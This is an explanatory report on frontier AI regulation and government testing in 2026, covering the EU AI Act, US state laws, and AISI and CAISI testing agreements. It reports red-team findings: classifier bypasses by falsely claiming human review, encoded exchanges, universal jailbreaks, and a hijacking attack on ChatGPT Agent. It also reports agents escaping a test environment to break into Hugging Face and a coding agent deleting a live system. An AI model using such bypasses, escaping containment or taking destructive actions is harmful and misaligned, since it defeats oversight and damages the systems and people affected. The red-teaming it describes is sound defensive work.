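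By early December there was no public record of a frontier developer being evaluated, required to take measures or fined under the act. The act's newest rule, which has little to do with frontier safety, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. It took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

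### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025. Amendments by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026).

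Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to a summary of emerging US rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | Frontier developers |
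| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar reporting duty |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, the same as New York's maximum for a first offence. The EU's maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion.

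New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident both run from when the developer finds out. If the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had counted as such an incident, OpenAI, which identified its agents on 20 July, would have had until 4 August to report it in California. New York's law, had it been in force, would have required a report by 23 July.

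But the developer may not have had to report the break-in at all, in which case the faster deadline would be of little use. New York's list of reportable incidents includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and California's list is nearly identical. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems might not meet that condition, or the narrow one for models that deceive their developers.

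A related weakness of published frameworks is that developers write their own. Brookings, a think tank, is optimistic about California's version because it thinks the law's standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, while annual framework updates and quarterly summaries for officials provide regular information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) disagrees. The advocacy group preferred the RAISE Act as the New York legislature passed it, before Hochul's amendments. That version required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

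The critics are right on one point, that California's law gives developers little reason to make precise commitments. Mengesha describes the resulting preference for vague ones. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but that helps officials only if the framework is definite enough to enforce. Suppose that one company promises to delay any model that scores above 20% on a particular bioweapons test, and another promises to "take appropriate steps" if it becomes concerned. Officials could establish that the first company had broken its promise, but the second company's promise is almost impossible to break. Even a vague framework is public, though, so a legislator or journalist can ask why a competitor's is stricter.

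CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, in these laws and in bills elsewhere. There is still no federal equivalent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can use its general powers to demand information. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, in requests of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

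The FTC's demands cover more than the incident reports that the state laws require. But the agency is investigating possible harm to consumers after the fact, and it had not accused either company of breaking the law. A regulator that waits for such an investigation learns a lot about past failures but little about upcoming models.

### Employees and customers as sources

The duties described so far all require information from the company's management. Whistleblower laws let officials hear from employees as well. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Tam, Connecticut has taken a narrower approach than the other states, concentrating on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

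In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Its value for frontier AI is uncertain because most leading developers employ their researchers mainly outside the EU, where a European ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce.

Officials who don't know what to ask for can learn it from a tip. If an engineer told the AI Office that her company had run a containment test in March and shelved the results, officials could request that test by name under Article 91. The company would risk a fine if it denied that the results existed. Current and former employees played a similar part in the tobacco investigation.

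California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer on another team who found a problem might have to rely on general employment law, and a contractor might have even less protection. It is also hard to report anonymously if only a few people knew about a test, and a law against retaliation cannot make competitors hire someone they regard as disloyal.

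Employees can report only what someone inside the company has noticed. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, a whistleblower could not have disclosed its source. Whistleblowing works best against deliberate concealment, such as a withheld test result or a false statement to a regulator.

The EU also lets companies that build AI products on someone else's model complain if they believe the model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Such a company might notice that the documentation is wrong or that the model doesn't behave as described. But it would rarely see how the developer tests models internally, and it may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

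### What stays hidden

The largest legal doubt in the EU is whether the act covers models that are not yet on sale. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers have argued this exclusion puts developers' testing out of the Commission's reach. If they are right, the act may not cover an agent that escapes during an internal test, even if it damages a European company.

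Whether the exception applies depends largely on which model escaped. It covers use before a model goes on sale, so it easily fits a prototype that nobody has sold but is harder to apply to a model that was already on the market when the test took place. The Commission might also argue that how a company contains its prototypes shows how well it manages the risks of the models it sells. No court has ruled on either point, though the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may lead to a case that settles them.

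New York's law is clearer here because it also covers models that a company develops or operates in the state without selling them. The summaries of internal risk assessments that DIGIT receives should therefore cover unreleased models as well.

### Checking what companies declare

In November 2026 three civil society groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

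The Commission relies on developers to count the operations used in training and to report totals above the threshold of 10^25. A company that put its total at 9 × 10^24 when the true figure was 2 × 10^25 could avoid the presumption of systemic risk, and with it the duties in Article 55. Officials could check the figure against the company's electricity use or chip purchases, but they would need the staff and data to do it. This matters less for the best-known developers, because nobody doubts that their leading models exceed the threshold. False or selective test results from them would be a more serious problem.

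The fine for a misleading answer does not solve this, because it deters concealment only if developers are likely enough to be caught. They may not be if officials send written questions and have nothing to check the answers against. An evaluation would give officials test results to compare with the answers. The act does not provide for routine spot checks, but its second ground for evaluation, investigating a systemic risk, may be broad enough to allow frequent tests of the most capable models.

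The AI Office still has good reasons to begin with questions. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding that the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. If it skipped that step, the company could use the omission against it in court. Questions also take little staff time, which matters because only about 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. And a company that has just discovered a problem may need a few weeks to find out what happened, and an adversarial investigation during that time could make its engineers more guarded.

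Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, though he does not measure how much their conduct changed. He also warns that if dialogue with AI developers produces only vague assurances, they will conclude that the AI Office is unwilling to confront them.

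The follow-up questions of 6 November are so far consistent with the case for dialogue, since the Commission asked broadly, found the answers incomplete and asked again more precisely. Its next step should depend on what information is still missing. An evaluation can show what a model is capable of now, but not how many agents escaped last summer. For that, officials need the companies' logs, which they can demand under Article 91. If the logs are incomplete because nobody recorded what the agents did, a third letter will not help, and the Commission would do better to seek a binding commitment to keep proper records from now on.

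## What do governments gain from voluntary testing agreements, and how lasting is the access?

Before the European Commission gained the power to test frontier models in August 2026, two government bodies that could not compel anyone to hand over a model had already carried out dozens of tests. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial written answer to the UK Parliament by Kanishka Narayan (2025). CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Both totals are the governments' own and don't measure how thorough each test was.

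### How an agreement works

The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one in August 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* pointed out that a company faces no penalty for breaking a memorandum.

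In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so those agreements continued after a change of president, but on new terms. NIST's two announcements do not give the length of the testing period, the rules on publication or the conditions for ending an agreement.

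Once an agreement is in place, the developer chooses which version of a model to share. NIST says that companies frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers measure what a model can do. If a tester asks an ordinary commercial model for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not how capable the model is in biology. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks some of the usual guardrails, is more likely to answer. The tester can then return to the protected version and look for a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards.

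According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI and CAISI access to models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also supplied the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and the specific requests that its policies prohibit. Testers could see how its classifiers, programs that screen for attempts to misuse a model, scored each attack.

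The length of access varies. The British and American institutes had only "a limited period" of access to o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse lasted much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through two product launches that summer, with meetings about once a week.

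The institutes' own staff do the testing, but they can get help from the rest of government. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American team test o1's hacking ability. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. CAISI's current agreements also support testing in classified environments.

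The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1, and published an overview about two weeks after the release. AISI held back its biology results, possibly for security reasons, since a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone who wants to cause harm.

The results they did publish show how much depends on the choice of test. o1 solved 45% of the American team's 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. AISI used 47 challenges, most of them private, and o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 46% for the best comparison model. The version of o1 that both teams received also had trouble using software tools. They worked around this, but warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. A government that tests a model early may be testing a slightly different version from the one the public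 will get.

### What the testers found

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI's staff then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

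Early access helped CAISI understand how the product worked, but CAISI seems to have found the flaws after release. A skilled outsider might have found them too.

AISI's work on biological misuse depended much more on privileged access. OpenAI gave it safeguard prototypes, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous requests. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so AISI could keep probing after an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers.

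By the end of the testing, AISI could still find "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, but only with sophisticated techniques. Developing one also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start.

Government testers found that they could get past Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch for that one attack would not have stopped similar ones.

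OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025. Each company chose what to include and would have had little reason to mention a finding it had dismissed. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of safeguards, while NIST referred readers to the companies' posts for a description of the improvements. Neither company describes a finding that delayed or stopped a release, so the evidence that testing changes safeguards is much stronger than the evidence that it changes release decisions.

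A government can also benefit from a test even when the developer changes nothing. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI found Mythos substantially more capable at offensive hacking than any model it had assessed before. It also estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers used the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* to pass both findings on to companies that might be attacked.

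Few outsiders could have checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos, because the company had restricted the model to a small number of trusted organisations. Without AISI, British businesses would have had to rely largely on the word of the company promoting it.

### The dispute over AISI's access

By 9 September 2026 Anthropic had announced the next version of Mythos, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI, which raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the only government reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI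 models*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (relayed in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

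Politico's report relied on that official and one other unnamed person. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore fairly well established, but its effects are less clear.

Anthropic certainly withheld Mythos 5.1, but its reasons are unclear. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the White House's request as the cause. Politico wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

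There is less evidence that OpenAI withheld anything. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. But Kelly relied on Politico's report, and neither company had confirmed it.

It is also unclear whether the White House wanted to exclude AISI or only to go first. If American testers finished well before a launch, AISI could still test the model before release, which may be how it came to test Astra. If they took until launch day, AISI would lose that chance, even though nobody had formally refused it access.

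On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, announced that the government had been working with Washington to retain AISI's early access, according to Bloomberg's account in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In those first reports, a British minister vouched for the reversal, but the American side had not publicly confirmed it.

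Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, while the dispute was still going on. It said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, has sections on independent external testing for hacking, manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is unconfirmed whether AISI was among the testers. Narayan told Bloomberg that AISI "will be able to test the latest generation of models", but this prediction about access did not establish that testing had resumed.

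### Whose permission AISI needs

The episode suggests that AISI needs the developer's consent and at least the US government's tolerance. According to Politico, as relayed in enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, the companies had to choose between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic had particular reason to take that risk seriously. The US government had briefly forced it to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models in June, and AISI could not threaten anything comparable.

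Britain regained its access through lobbying. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. It came less than three weeks after Politico's report, far sooner than a lawsuit would have settled the matter. But the informality that allowed a quick resolution also leaves the current administration or the next one free to make the request again. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the outcome would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

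A British law requiring testing before release might have given Anthropic a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse the White House. It might also have made no difference, because Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations, and a law on models sold in Britain would not necessarily have covered it. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit, since it applies to models placed on the EU market. A statute can penalise a developer for refusing a test, but it can't easily make a foreign government let the model leave the country.

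CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, but it is in a stronger position because the companies it deals with are American and subject to the government's other decisions. CAISI announced its May agreements a day after reports that the administration was considering compulsory review before release, according to James, in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The companies may have wanted to cooperate anyway, but the timing suggests that goodwill was not their only reason.

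### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary testing is fast. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, with no formal notice, hearing or appeal. The steps the AI Act requires before an evaluation protect companies from arbitrary demands but would take far longer than a day.

Voluntary testing can also make companies unusually candid. A law can require a company to hand over a model's weights, as the EU's rules now do, but it is harder to make an engineer join a weekly call and explain which part of a safeguard worries her. Anthropic gave testers a list of known weaknesses so that they would not waste time looking for them. If a company faced a possible fine, its lawyers might advise against sharing such a list.

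AISI's lack of power probably helps here, because it weakens the ratchet effect. A developer can show AISI a weak safeguard without handing evidence to a body that can fine it or write the next rule. This explanation is hard to test, because nobody has compared what a developer tells AISI with what it tells a regulator about the same model.

Trust built over months also improves the tests. Both companies concluded that testers found more through long collaborations than through single evaluations before a launch. The teams that tested o1 thought that more time and resources could have broadened their findings. If a regulator had to start a new legal procedure for each model, its staff might never learn a system well enough to find the more complicated faults.

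These arrangements work as well as they do because developers also benefit from them. OpenAI and Anthropic received free help from specialists in hacking, biology and intelligence analysis, and could tell customers that governments had tested their products. A developer's interests largely match the government's when a finding lets it repair a safeguard and launch on time, but they diverge when a finding is a reason to postpone a profitable release. Nearly all the published successes involve repairs that allowed an on-time launch, so they are poor evidence of how a developer would respond to a reason for delay.

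### The case against

A developer can stop sharing models at any time. Anthropic includes testing by AISI and CAISI in its *Voluntary commitments*, and the British government did not penalize it for withholding Mythos 5.1. AISI can still test a model after launch if it gets access, and testers found some weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards that way. But by then AISI has missed the period when the developer could change the safeguards before anyone used the model, as eWeek observed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

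Voluntary testing also covers only what the developer agrees to show. Testers who have a copy of a model can find out what it is able to do, but not how carefully the company contains it. Government testers with copies of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might have discovered that the models were good at hacking, but they would not have learned about the faults in OpenAI's test environment that let the agents out.

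Other problems appear only in use. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. They argue that the largest gap in monitoring is between laboratory tests and real deployment, where an agent works with old software and with operators who do not fully understand it. Some of the monitoring they propose, such as collecting conversations that users have posted publicly, does not require a developer's cooperation, so a government that invested in it would still have a source of information if a testing agreement ended.

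Secrecy about testing makes it harder to notice when a developer refuses access. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Yet ministers told the Lords in June that AISI had received Mythos and Fable, and de Zoete volunteered in September that it had received Astra.

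When the government discloses only some of the models that AISI has tested, it weakens the pressure on developers to cooperate, because outsiders can't infer from its silence that a developer refused testing.

Parliament has also had trouble obtaining information from AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, the committee's chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026). This may just have been poor scheduling, but if MPs cannot question AISI promptly, they will find it hard to judge whether its access is good enough or whether Britain needs a law.

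Voluntary testing may also reduce the demand for such a law. In October 2025 another parliamentary question asked the government to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan began his answer by describing AISI's voluntary work. In the United States, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the 2024 memorandum, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic read this as a veiled criticism of California's SB 1047. Neither remark shows that legislators would have acted differently without voluntary testing.

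OpenAI has since asked for more than voluntary testing. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a national framework in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced systems and a stronger CAISI provides lasting capacity to do it. OpenAI would benefit from one national regime replacing several state ones, but its proposal still weakens the claim that developers will cooperate with government testers only while no law governs the testing.

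In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate started with four inspectors, while AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. But that year's Factory Act allowed its inspectors to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

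## Can a government steer developers without a law?

A government with no law on frontier AI can threaten to pass one. It can also withhold contracts, declare a company a security risk, criticise it in public or privately ask it to change its plans. US officials used most of these methods in 2026 and obtained delayed launches, new safeguards and earlier access to models. Their most forceful intervention, which took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June, relied on export control law.

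### Why a firm might obey a law that does not exist

Political scientists call the threat of legislation the "shadow of hierarchy". *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert, 2008) uses the idea to study voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries. An industry that expects a strict law has a reason to offer something milder first, and to keep its promise as long as the law remains a real possibility.

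In a simple version, a firm keeps a voluntary pledge if

cost of the pledge < fall in the chance of a law × cost of the law

Suppose a pledge to undergo audits costs a developer $20 million, and the law it fears would cost it $400 million. If keeping the pledge cuts the chance of that law from 30% to 20%, the developer saves $40 million on average, so it is better off keeping the pledge. If the legislature is unlikely to act anyway, and the pledge only cuts the chance from 4% to 2%, the average saving is $8 million and the developer is better off breaking the pledge.

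Legislators respond to the conduct of a whole industry, so each firm may hope that the others will behave well enough to avert a law even if it behaves badly itself. This is less of a problem with six developers than with thousands of factories, because one developer's breach would be easy to notice.

In the United States the threat of a strict federal law was weak for most of 2026. State laws were a more credible threat.

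Governments can also use their position as customers, but a threat to stop buying is weak if their own agencies want the product. Early in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). There is no public sign that Anthropic gave way. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In September the legal dispute continued while Anthropic expanded its services for other parts of government (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026).

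### When firms do what they promised

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when firms keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the EPA under a policy that offered lower penalties to firms that also committed to policing themselves. They tested whether, and under what conditions, these facilities' compliance then improved.

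Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

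The finding suggests that a threat can get a firm to make a promise without making the firm want to keep it, which is awkward for a government that relies on threats. This does not contradict Héritier and Eckert, who studied the general prospect of legislation, not warnings from officials to particular plants. The study also could not assign threats at random, so the facilities that came forward unprompted may have been better run in ways the data did not capture.

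Unlike the EPA, the American officials dealing with frontier AI had no inspectors and no set rules to check, so the close surveillance that Short and Toffel found important was largely missing.

### How Fable 5 went offline

The administration began with a voluntary scheme. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allowed up to 30 days.

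Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive it next.

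The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. This is narrower than a ban on mandatory licensing, which is how Axios described it. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the administration used one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take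 down Fable and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

Persuasion failed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Although the government applied pressure first, Anthropic suspended access in response to a legal order.

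According to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, the order was an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. With such a letter, officials can require a particular company to get a licence for a particular export without first publishing a general rule. A legal analysis on Mondaq called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

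The two sides disagree about whether it was justified. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Officials also acted partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos, according to one source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls over access by a foreign entity, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026).

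The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also led to harmless requests being refused more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its research.

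Anthropic found in its own tests that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If these accounts are right, the new classifier did little for security, and the promises of access and staff were more valuable.

### After Fable, a request was enough

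Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied, releasing the model first to a small group of partners and telling the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users who had expected an open launch. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

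The Center argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, and one person familiar with the Fable episode told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Officials had shown that they could remove a model from the market within a day, so even a polite request now came with an implied threat.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had chosen these partners themselves (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). CNBC's sources were anonymous, and the White House said participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be accurate, because no rule obliged a developer to submit its list of partners, but a developer that refused had reason to fear an order like the one Anthropic received.

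The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it showed the draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and said it had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that those companies agreed to the arrangement, but outsiders did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. By September officials were also asking developers to keep new models from AISI until American testers had finished.

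### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring worked. An independent external auditor would assess the same controls, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

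Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The law firm also warned that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow the pace of AI.

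Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence official and the task force's vice chair, was to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems early.

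The task force's first case came from Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the company's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He made the developer responsible for its agents' actions and said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force's leaders also warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

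This is an example of the shadow of hierarchy, since officials asked for voluntary reports while mentioning that they might make them compulsory. But the warning, like a fine, depends on the government detecting incidents, and it can much more easily notice odd visa applications on its own website than an agent that escapes inside a company's network.

On 3 December the White House and the signatories agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reported:

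| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make the Accord easier to check. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion. How much the auditor could establish would depend on its access, which the deadlines do not settle. A company could also meet every deadline with weak standards, because the companies set the standards themselves.

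### How earlier pledges held up

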